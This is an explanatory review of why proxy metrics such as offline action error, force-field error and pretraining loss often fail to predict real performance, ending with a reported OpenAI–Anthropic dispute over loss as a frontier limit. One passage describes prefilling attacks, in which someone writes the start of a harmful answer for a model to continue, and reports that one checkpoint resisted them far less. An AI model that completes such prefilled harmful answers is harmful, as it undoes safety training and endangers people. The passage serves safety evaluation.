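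An offline measure can track success more closely if it only counts errors at critical moments. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent mark the critical parts of each demonstration, such as a grasp or an insertion, and measured action error only in those parts, allowing for small differences in timing. Across 27 simulated controllers, this measure had a correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for ordinary error.

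Ordinary error ranked controllers perfectly when they differed only in how long they had trained. But among three architectures, it would have picked one whose success rate was 26 percentage points below the best, and among controllers trained on different amounts of data, higher error went with higher success (a correlation of +0.90). By contrast, Cowling found that error and success both improved as demonstrations were added, so the effect may depend on the task. The new measure picked the best controller in every comparison, although each involved only three to six candidates. It probably wouldn't detect an arm that never starts moving, because it doesn't score an opening pause.

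### Planners that find a model's mistakes

In model-based reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict how its environment will respond to an action. A planner then uses the model to simulate many action sequences and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. Errors can build up over the simulated steps, and the search adds to the problem by often favoring plans whose reward the model overestimates. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) therefore argues that better average accuracy doesn't prevent serious failures.

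Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans. One model rates every plan 1 point too high, which leaves their order unchanged. Another rates 999 plans correctly but overrates a bad one by 100 points. The second model's average error is 0.1, a tenth of the first's, but a planner using it may well choose the bad plan.

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lambert, Amos and colleagues compared prediction with reward for 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. When they measured likelihood on recordings of expert performance, models that predicted better tended to lead to more reward. This trend did not hold on data that covered a wider range of situations.

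They also searched for changes to one cart model's last layer, which holds about 1% of its parameters, that would reduce reward without reducing likelihood. The changes they found cut reward from 176 to 98, while likelihood rose slightly. This shows that two models with nearly the same likelihood can perform very differently, but it doesn't show that ordinary training often produces a model this bad.

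More recent work studies models that compress each camera image into a list of numbers and predict the next list. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) trained one such model for five more epochs on a block-pushing task. In the first epoch, prediction error fell by 32% and planning success rose from 90.0% to 94.4%. Over the next four, error fell by another 11%, but success rose to only 94.7%. Across the 15 checkpoints from three training runs, the correlation between error and success was −0.01.

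That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. If success had kept rising at the first epoch's rate, an 11% fall in error would have added about 1.5 percentage points, which is less than the roughly 4 to 7 points that Cheung and He say a single evaluation can detect. Their result on a navigation task is more convincing, because error fell by 93% but success changed by −0.7 points, with an uncertainty range from −4.2 to +3.1.

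*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three checkpoints of the same kind of model on that navigation task. The one with the lowest prediction error was the worst at planning far ahead, although differences in how much history the models used might explain this. A measure tied to the planner's choices may be more useful. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) found that planning gains followed such a measure more closely than they followed prediction error.

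### Blurred weather forecasts

Many AI weather models also use their own output as input. A model might predict the weather six hours ahead, use that forecast to predict the next six hours, and repeat this until the forecast reaches ten days. Training on squared error rewards the model for blurring any feature it can't locate exactly.

Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of three neighbouring towns, each equally likely to be hit. The table shows the squared error summed over the three towns and averaged over the possible outcomes.

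| Forecast | Rain in the three towns (mm) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Storm over the middle town | 0, 10, 0 | 133 |
| No storm | 0, 0, 0 | 100 |
| Blurred storm | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 67 |

If the forecast puts the storm over the wrong town, its squared error is 100 for the rain that didn't fall there and another 100 for the rain that fell elsewhere. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, and it gives a slightly misplaced storm a worse score than no storm at all. Expected squared error is always lowest for the average of the possible outcomes, which here is the blurred forecast, even though light rain in all three towns is not one of those outcomes. The blurred forecast might be good enough for someone managing a reservoir that serves all three towns, but if the towns issue flood warnings at 8 mm, it would never trigger one.

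A storm's position is less certain the further ahead a model forecasts, so blurring the storm reduces squared error more at longer range. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a 2023 model trained on squared error, produces smoother maps as the range increases.

A spectral diagnostic can reveal this blurring by splitting a weather map into waves of different lengths and comparing the strength of each with real weather. In the example, the squares of the rainfall amounts add up to 100 for the real storm but only 33 for the blurred one, and the missing strength is mostly in the short waves. Moving a storm across the map doesn't change its spectrum, so a forecast could get a perfect spectral score with the storm in the wrong country. Forecasters therefore still need a measure of position.

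In tests on extreme events, AI models trained on squared error have shown a similar weakness. They have often predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones well but underestimated their winds. Blurring is part of the reason, but the models' historical training data also understate the strongest winds.

Google DeepMind's later GenCast avoids blurring by generating many possible forecasts instead of one average. Each forecast can contain a sharp storm, and the differences between forecasts show how uncertain the storm's position is. But a developer who used squared error to compare one of these forecasts with a blurred one would probably reject the sharp one. In the example, a sharp storm over a randomly chosen town has twice the expected squared error of the blurred forecast.

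### Simulations that fall apart

Molecular simulations feed their results back far more often than weather models do. A force field predicts the force on each atom, the simulation moves the atoms a tiny distance, and the force field predicts the forces again. Researchers train neural networks as force fields because quantum-mechanical calculations are too slow for long simulations. They usually compare the networks by their average force error on held-out arrangements of atoms.

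In *Forces are not Enough*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested whether that error predicts useful simulations. They trained nine force fields and ran each in five simulations of liquid water, each lasting up to 500 picoseconds (half a million steps). They counted a simulation as unstable once the distances between atoms became physically unrealistic. The table shows five of the force fields, each trained on 10,000 arrangements.

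| Force field | Force error (meV/Å) | Average stable time (ps) | Error in the spacing of oxygen atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemNet-T | 0.7 | 25 | 0.22 |
| DimeNet | 1.4 | 30 | 0.27 |
| NequIP | 1.5 | 500 | 0.06 |
| DeepPot-SE | 5.8 | 247 | 0.07 |
| SphereNet | 16.1 | 500 | 0.89 |

GemNet-T had the lowest force error of all nine force fields, but its simulations lasted only 25 picoseconds on average. More training data and shorter time steps didn't fix this. Collapses usually began when a small local error moved some atoms into an arrangement missing from the training data, where the force field could predict extreme forces. DeepPot-SE had about eight times GemNet-T's force error, yet it stayed stable ten times as long and reproduced the spacing of water molecules much better. Stability isn't enough either, since SphereNet completed every simulation but got the spacing badly wrong.

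The mismatch depends on the material. In a solid lithium conductor, most of the force fields were stable, and lower force error generally went with better predictions of how quickly the lithium ions moved.

In *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals*, Usman, Suleymanova and colleagues (2026) tested five force fields on a 149-atom cadmium selenide particle and found that low force errors still did not guarantee stable simulations. Allegro had the lowest force errors, but its simulations remained unstable even after the researchers added 95 training examples chosen for their uncertainty. NequIP's simulations were stable for a nanosecond without any added examples. All the tests used one starting structure and one temperature, so the ranking of the architectures may not hold under other conditions.

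*Benchmarking machine-learning interatomic potentials using classical force fields* (2026) found a smaller effect. Force fields that differed in accuracy mostly produced similar structures, though some were unstable. A simulation test is still a sensible precaution. The *MLIPAudit* (2025) benchmark set includes one that simulates large biological molecules for 100 picoseconds and checks for temperature spikes and drifting hydrogen atoms.

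### A test that makes the loss useful again

Despite these failures, prediction error may become useful again once developers exclude models with a particular fault. Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, using a test based on the conservation of energy.

The total energy of an isolated group of atoms should stay constant. For a simulation to respect this, the forces must first be the slopes of a single energy function, so that moving the atoms around a closed path takes no net work. Some networks predict forces directly instead, which is faster but usually breaks this rule. The energy function must also be smooth, because a simulation moves atoms in small jumps. With time step h and total simulated time t, the drift in energy is at most

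C × h² + C_N × h^N × t

where N is the number of times the energy function can be differentiated with smooth, bounded results, and C and C_N are constants. The first term doesn't grow as the simulation gets longer, but the second does. A rough energy function has a small N or a large C_N, either of which allows more drift.

The researchers trained versions of their force field, eSEN, each with one design choice changed. They then checked for energy drift in simulations of materials and molecules unlike those in the training data.

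| Version of eSEN | Energy error (meV/atom) | Force error (meV/Å) | Conserved energy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.02 | 43.96 | Yes |
| Different functions for encoding distance | 17.65 | 44.83 | Yes |
| Direct prediction of forces | 18.66 | 43.62 | No |
| Limit on the number of neighbours | 17.30 | 44.11 | No |
| No smoothing at the distance cutoff | 17.60 | 44.69 | No |

Test error was almost no help in predicting the failures. The version that predicted forces directly even had the lowest force error in the table. Limiting the number of neighbours caused problems because a tiny movement can replace one atom on the neighbour list with another, which makes the force jump.

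Among the models that conserved energy, lower test error correlated with better predictions of thermal conductivity and vibrational entropy, but the correlation was weaker when models that did not conserve energy were included. For example, eqV2, which predicts forces directly, nearly matched a larger eSEN at identifying stable materials, with an F1 classification score of 0.815 against 0.831, but its error on thermal conductivity was about five times as large.

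Fu and colleagues suggest that developers could rely on test error during development if they first require models to pass the energy test. This seems reasonable, but the evidence comes from a modest number of models, many of them variants of eSEN. A model that passes on one material may also fail on another. In the 2022 experiments, GemNet-T conserved energy in the lithium conductor, yet its water simulations collapsed. Developers should therefore run the test on the kind of material they plan to simulate. They still need test error, because a force field can conserve energy perfectly while predicting the wrong energies.

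Cowling's robot results fit the same pattern, since action error was a good guide for SmolVLA once the arm had moved. But finding out whether an arm will move currently takes trials on the robot. Cowling proposes checking this offline by showing a controller the opening frames of held-out demonstrations and seeing whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. Nobody has yet shown that this check predicts how often the real arm starts moving.

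## Models with the same pretraining loss and different abilities

Language models with nearly the same loss can differ in ways that show up only after further training, just as force fields with nearly the same test error can differ in whether they conserve energy. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict tokens in a huge collection of general text. They then post-train most models before anyone uses them, usually by fine-tuning on examples of good answers and often by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a person or program accepts. The pretraining loss describes the model before post-training, but a developer choosing between pretrained models wants the one that will be best afterwards.

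### Many networks behind one loss

Pretraining loss depends only on the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, so networks that work differently inside can have the same loss. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, tested whether such networks are equally useful for other tasks. They generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate the true probability of every token and the lowest loss any model could reach. They trained models to fill in missing tokens, then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations to label parts of a sentence's grammatical structure. The lowest possible loss for the text in this table was 3.196.

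| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table has a perfect loss but the worst accuracy on both tasks. Its classifier receives only the probabilities, while the ordinary network probably also represents some of the grammar it used to calculate them.

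Nobody would train a model to be bad at later tasks, so the middle row shows only that such a model can exist. But Liu and colleagues also found differences between models trained normally. Larger models were 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points more accurate than smaller ones with almost the same loss, depending on the text. Accuracy also kept rising after the loss had stopped falling.

### Flat and sharp minima

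Liu and colleagues explain these differences by how flat the loss is around a trained model. Small changes to the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) barely raise the loss at a flat minimum but raise it steeply at a sharp one.

Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, and outputs a × b, which should equal 1. Its loss is (ab − 1)², so the settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 both have a loss of zero. If someone adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each parameter, the expected loss at either setting becomes

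σ² × (a² + b²) + σ⁴

With σ = 0.1, this is 0.02 for the first setting and 1.00 for the second.

For real networks, Liu and colleagues measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvature along each parameter. In the example, the trace is 2(a² + b²), or 4 for the first setting and about 200 for the second. In the comparison on a third labelling task, both networks had a loss of 3.20, but the ordinary one had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the deliberately harmed one had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%.

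Ordinary training tends to find flat minima. Each step uses a small random batch of text, and because text is never fully predictable, the parameters keep jittering even when the loss can't fall any further. Liu and colleagues prove that, for small steps and under some smoothness assumptions, this jitter slowly moves a network through minima with the same loss towards flatter ones. That would explain why accuracy improved after the loss had levelled off.

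Both settings in the example always output 1, so flatness alone doesn't make a model more capable. Liu and colleagues give a case where flatness does matter. A small network must predict whether a hidden bracket is opening or closing, in a string with equal numbers of each. It can do this with two neurons that count brackets, or with many random neurons whose contributions largely cancel out. Both solutions predict perfectly, but the counting solution is flatter, and it is the one that helps with a later task, measuring the imbalance between opening and closing brackets in any string.

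All of this evidence comes from simplified text and models close to the lowest possible loss. Language models trained on real text rarely get that close, but small differences in loss can be a poor guide for them too. *ArchSpace* (2026) compares pretraining runs with different learning rates and batch sizes. The lowest validation loss was 2.4878, and two other runs came close, at 2.4933 and 2.4958. On every benchmark compared, one of these two runs scored highest, and which one varied by task. Some of this may be benchmark noise, but the developers considered the task rankings when they chose a recipe.

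### Extra experts that help with facts but not maths

In an ordinary transformer, every parameter helps process every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead has several subnetworks, called experts, in each layer, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Adding experts therefore increases the number of parameters without adding much computation per token.

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained many mixture-of-experts models on the same 125 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, science and a little code. They varied the network's width (512, 1,024 or 2,048), the number of experts per layer (8 to 256) and the number of experts used for each token (2 to 16). Sparsity is the share of experts that a token doesn't use. With two experts per token, it rises from 75% with 8 experts per layer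 to 99.2% with 256.

Adding experts steadily lowered both training and validation loss. It also improved results on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage. Results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved up to a point and then got worse. A developer using pretraining loss to choose the number of experts would have gone well past that point.

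Log loss on the correct GSM8K answers got worse too, so the way accuracy is scored wasn't the cause. Measuring loss on those answers would have revealed the problem, which wasn't visible in the average loss over all the pretraining text. Models trained mostly on Python code showed a similar pattern on two programming benchmarks, once they used enough parameters per token.

The fixed amount of text may explain the decline. Each added expert reduces the number of tokens the others are trained on, and mathematics scores peaked at around 20 training tokens per parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for 125 billion tokens. Factual recall kept improving with more parameters, perhaps because they can store more facts. Models that used more experts, and therefore more computation, for each token also did better at mathematics, even when their pretraining loss was the same. Nakamura and colleagues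 acknowledge that the best number of experts could be higher with more training text.

They also tested whether post-training would remove the pattern. They trained the models on GSM8K's practice problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. This raised scores overall, but models with too many experts still did worse than models with fewer. Taking the most common of 128 answers to each problem didn't change the pattern either.

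Pretraining loss predicted ability better in *Parameters vs FLOPs* by Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025). On tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, a model's error rate closely followed its pretraining loss at every level of sparsity. On reading comprehension, however, sparser models did worse than denser ones with the same loss.

Both studies found that pretraining loss is a good guide to performance on knowledge and everyday language, and that using more computation per token can help on other tasks even when it doesn't lower the loss. Only Nakamura and colleagues found that results got worse as the loss fell. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models reached a lower loss for the same training budget, which could make up for their disadvantage in reading comprehension. They also found that mixture-of-experts models gained more than ordinary ones from writing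 out their reasoning. They warn that their conclusions may depend on the scale of their experiments. For now, pretraining loss seems a reasonable way to choose the number of experts for a model that mainly needs to know facts, but a risky one for a model that needs to do mathematics or write code.

### Longer pretraining and worse fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also reverse the ranking of two checkpoints from the same run. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, its benchmark scores kept improving until pretraining ended at 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on a set of conversations, the final checkpoint did up to 3% worse than the one from 2.3 trillion tokens on AlpacaEval, which tests how well models respond to instructions, and about 2%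 worse on science questions. Overall, it was no better than a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. As they explain it, more pretraining improves a model but also makes it more sensitive to changes in its parameters. To show this, they trained small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added the same amount of random noise to the parameters of each. The noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained longer, so the perplexity of the noisy models first fell with more training and then rose.

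They also prove that this happens in a simple linear network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Learning a pattern of strength s reduces the loss by s². But it also gives noise something new to damage, which costs at least 2dγ²s, where d is the number of inputs and γ is the size of the noise. With noise, the loss therefore changes by at least

2dγ²s − s²

This is positive whenever s is smaller than 2dγ². The weak patterns the network learns late in training therefore do more harm than good if someone later disturbs its parameters enough.

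A lower learning rate during fine-tuning disturbs the parameters less, but the model may learn the new task less well. When Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each small model, longer pretraining still led to worse results on some tasks. They found no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so it isn't clear when larger models would be affected.

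The amount of text may not be the only cause. OLMo-1B's learning rate also fell during pretraining, so its later checkpoints had been trained on more text and at a lower learning rate, although the experiments with small models removed the difference in learning rate. *Training dynamics impact post-training* (2025) found that learning-rate schedules and checkpoint averaging both affect how much quantisation, which stores parameters with fewer digits, harms a model.

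Liu and colleagues' models, by contrast, improved with extra training, perhaps because they had almost reached the lowest possible loss. Springer and colleagues point out that models trained on web text rarely get that close. Extra training may make a model more fragile while it is still learning weak patterns, but once the model has nothing left to learn, training can only move it towards flatter minima.

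Developers can also train for flatness directly. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* uses a method that looks for parameters where even the most harmful small change would leave the loss low. Adding a short phase of this method to the training of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics and by 40% after quantisation to 4 bits. This is better evidence than a correlation because the experiment changed the training and measured the result.

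It is less clear that developers should choose models by measuring flatness. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared eight fine-tuned models, four trained with AdamW and four with Muon, a newer optimiser. Sharpness, the opposite of flatness, had a rank correlation of −0.71 with scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, compared with −0.36 for loss. Eight models are too few to be confident about the difference, though the Muon models were flatter and scored higher on all four fine-tuning datasets. Measuring flatness as well as loss did not help in choosing a learning rate and batch size for the fine-tuning task itself. The better optimiser may also depend on the amount of pretraining text, as *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports.

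### Sudden changes between checkpoints

Overtraining builds up gradually, but a model can also change abruptly while its loss looks stable. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo3, a more recent open model, on simple prompts that contain a misleading pattern. One prompt shows a series of sums with the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on, then a sum whose answer breaks the sequence. To get it right, the model has to do the arithmetic instead of copying the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

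Wen and colleagues suspect that general methods and shallow shortcuts compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the latest training text can determine which prevails. Averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

They then gave the same post-training to two checkpoints, one that did consistently well on their tests (at 4.5 trillion tokens) and one that did badly (at 4.9 trillion).

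| Test | 4.5 trillion tokens | 4.9 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, after mathematics training | 36.3% | 29.8% |
| Robustness to prefilling attacks, after general training | 53% | 21% |

In a prefilling attack, someone writes the first few words of a harmful answer and has the model continue. A robustly aligned model should still refuse. Both checkpoints were trained on the same 50,000 examples, including 1,000 about safety, but the later one was much easier to attack this way. The choice of checkpoint can therefore affect how well safety training works.

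Loss would probably not have helped to choose between them. Pretraining loss looked stable, as did scores on ten common datasets. If anything, loss tends to fall slightly as pretraining continues, which would favour the worse checkpoint. Choosing the last checkpoint, as is common, would also have failed, because the checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens also beat the final checkpoints from pretraining and from the stage that followed it.

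This comparison used two extremes, so most pairs of checkpoints probably differ less. The simple tests also often give inconsistent results. For example, checkpoints' scores on two sets of film reviews with swapped labels had a correlation of only 0.43. The gap of 6.5 percentage points on GPQA could be partly due to chance because the benchmark has only a few hundred questions, but the gap in robustness is harder to attribute to chance.

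Some differences between checkpoints may be nearly arbitrary. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), researchers made a tiny change to a model's parameters at a sensitive point in pretraining and trained both versions for another 200 steps. The two versions had similar validation losses but gave different answers to 16.2% of benchmark questions. Their accuracy could still be similar if each was right on some questions the other got wrong.

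### When perplexity predicts fine-tuned performance

Perplexity does much better in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025). Some models do well on a benchmark because their training data happened to include similar questions. To make comparisons fairer, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same training questions from a benchmark before testing it on that benchmark. They did this for 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They also measured each model's perplexity, in bits per byte, on articles and posts from 2025, which were too recent to be in any of the models' training data.

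The table shows the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between two measures. It also shows the share of model pairs that both measures rank in the same order, as implied by tau when ties are ignored.

| Measures compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two benchmarks, without fine-tuning | 0.52 | 76% |
| Two benchmarks, after fine-tuning | 0.76 | 88% |
| Perplexity and a benchmark, without fine-tuning | 0.48 | 74% |
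| Perplexity before fine-tuning and a benchmark after it, base models | 0.78 | 89% |
| Perplexity before fine-tuning and a benchmark after it, instruction-tuned models | 0.51 | 76% |

For base models, which have had only pretraining, perplexity predicted a benchmark score after fine-tuning about as well as the fine-tuned score on another benchmark did. It was much less useful for models already trained to follow instructions, because that training tends to improve benchmark scores while making ordinary text harder for the model to predict.

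The result for base models is compatible with the failures described above, because Zhang and colleagues compared very different models, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Suppose that each extra nat of loss lowers a model's score after fine-tuning by 30 points, and that other features of its recipe can raise or lower the score by up to 3 points. If two models have losses of 2.0 and 2.5, the expected gap is 15 points, and the other features can't reverse it. But the best two losses in *ArchSpace* differed by only 0.0055, which gives an expected gap of less than 0.2 points, so the other features would usually determine which model scored higher. Perplexity could therefore rank nine in ten pairs of base models correctly and still be little help in choosing between checkpoints with nearly equal losses.

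The type of fine-tuning matters too. Zhang and colleagues trained only a small number of parameters and tested each model on the task it had just learned. Springer and colleagues also tested whether models had forgotten earlier abilities, and found some of the damage in those tests. A developer who needs a model for one narrow task may therefore rely on perplexity more than one who wants a general assistant.

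When losses are close, developers can compare the candidates after brief fine-tuning. *No Second Run* (2026) does this during pretraining by giving each checkpoint the same small amount of fine-tuning. Some checkpoints seemed to have stopped improving when tested directly, but their scores after fine-tuning were still rising. Fine-tuning also changed the checkpoints' ranking. Developers who relied on the direct scores could have stopped the run too early or changed a recipe that was working.

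### Choosing a model for reinforcement learning

A model's score after fine-tuning can also be a poor predictor of its score after reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters on worked solutions, trained them further with reinforcement learning, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. For one Llama model, scores after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in final scores.

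Repeating the same examples was one reason that better scores after fine-tuning did not always lead to better final scores after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning a Mistral model for up to four epochs kept improving its score, but its final score stopped improving after two epochs of fine-tuning. A Qwen model's final score fell with more fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning had raised its score at first. Fine-tuning on short, simple solutions also produced quick gains, but led to worse final results than fine-tuning on a random mixture.

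Loss on held-out solutions was a better warning sign. It rose as the models memorised their training examples, and models with a higher loss gained less from reinforcement learning. Scores could keep improving while this loss rose, as Ni and colleagues also found in pretraining. The rise may do little harm if training ends there, but it matters if reinforcement learning follows, because the model then has to learn by trying different answers. Kang and colleagues suggest discarding any model that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another model.

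*SignalReasoner* (2026) reports a similar case in a model for problems about wireless signals. During fine-tuning, validation loss fell from 1.01 to 0.684 and then rose to about 0.71. Reinforcement learning worked noticeably better when it started from an earlier checkpoint than from the last one.

Kang and colleagues also recommend pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose model A always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while model B has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. With one attempt, A does better, solving 50% to B's 30%. With 16 attempts, A still solves 50%, but B solves 99.7% (1 − 0.7¹⁶). Reinforcement learning can therefore reward correct answers on almost every problem with B, but on only half with A.

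Replacing the fine-tuned score with held-out loss and pass@k at a large k improved the rank correlation with final results by up to 0.5. Held-out loss takes less compute to measure, but it worked here for comparing versions of one model fine-tuned on similar data. When the fine-tuning data differ, as with short and long solutions, a lower loss may partly reflect greater similarity between the fine-tuning and held-out data, so pass@k is probably the safer test.

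## The dispute over pretraining loss as a measure of frontier AI

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree publicly about how useful pretraining loss is as a measure of models that are then trained with reinforcement learning. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki proposed that all developers share this measure and agree not to cross limits based partly on it until they could monitor AI well enough. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published Anthropic's losses in return, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

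Developers could use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a pretrained model will be, compare companies, or decide when to stop. Pachocki and Kaplan seem to agree about forecasting and differ mainly over the limit.

### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly harness it. If a text contains a long calculation followed by its answer, a model that can do the calculation will give the right answer a higher probability than one that has only learned what answers tend to look like. Better prediction can therefore be a sign of broader ability, even though nobody trained the model on that ability separately.

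OpenAI has tracked the loss of its base models since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured loss on internal code kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

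These differences look small because loss is a logarithm. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of 37%. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47%, and a loss of 0.69 to 50%.

Pretraining loss has fallen very unevenly. The blogger TheZvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), writing for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

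The factor of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI published figures for only 13 models and that METR's estimate ranges from about four to ten depending on how it fits the trend. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out code set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact, though TheZvi doubts it.

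The published losses may contain an artefact, because OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the figures correct for this. Suppose each new token covers 5% more code on average. GPT-4o's loss of roughly 0.904 per new token would then equal 0.861 per old token, making it clearly better at prediction than GPT-4, although the published losses differ by only about 0.006. Such an error would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was, but it wouldn't explain a fall among later models that share the same tokens.

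The acceleration could also be real but temporary. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date is close to the bend in METR's graph. gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation, but it is a good reason not to extend the steeper line far into the future.

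### Forecasting what a model can do

A faster fall in loss doesn't necessarily mean abilities are improving faster by the same factor. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, nevertheless finds it striking how well loss still tracks perceived real-world performance.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But reinforcement learning can then greatly improve the model's performance on tasks without changing the published loss. The examples below are Kaplan's, as tabulated in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The capability score combines results from many benchmarks.

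| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |

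OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. They score 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. Someone choosing by loss would pick GPT-4.5, although it scores 12 points below o3. Controlled experiments had already shown that models with equal loss can differ in ability, and these figures suggest that the differences can be large in major commercial models.

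The table is consistent with using loss to forecast a base model's strength. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which did not have the reasoning training that o1 and o3 had, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. But this is only one pair, and Kaplan chose the examples to illustrate a problem, so the table can't show how often loss ranks models correctly.

Pachocki already allows for part of this objection in the post. OpenAI acknowledges that written reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, and the limits Pachocki proposes would use other measurements as well as loss.

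### How a capability index works

Anthropic's score is its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which the research group Epoch AI publishes. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short guide to Anthropic's method, explains that it uses item response theory to put models and benchmarks on the same scale. In a common form of this theory, a model with capability C has an expected score on a benchmark of difficulty D equal to

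1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where s controls how steeply scores rise with capability. A fitting program chooses the values of C, D and s that best match all the available results.

Suppose s is 0.1 and two benchmarks have difficulties of 130 and 150. A model that scores 73% on the easier benchmark has a capability of 140, and so does a model that scores 27% on the harder one. The method can therefore compare models with scores on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models have scores on both to establish the benchmarks' difficulties.

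Like loss, the index is still a single aggregate number. Suppose a science benchmark and a programming benchmark both have a difficulty of 140. A model that scores 73% in science and 27% in programming gets a capability of 140, and so does a model that scores 50% on both, although a user who needs a model for programming should prefer the second. The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks, and Anthropic includes some of its own.

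Small differences in an index may not mean much either. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 Pro an ECI of 150.5, with an uncertainty range from 147.4 to 157.3. If Anthropic's index is about as uncertain, the three-point gap between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.6 could be noise, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is much less likely to be.

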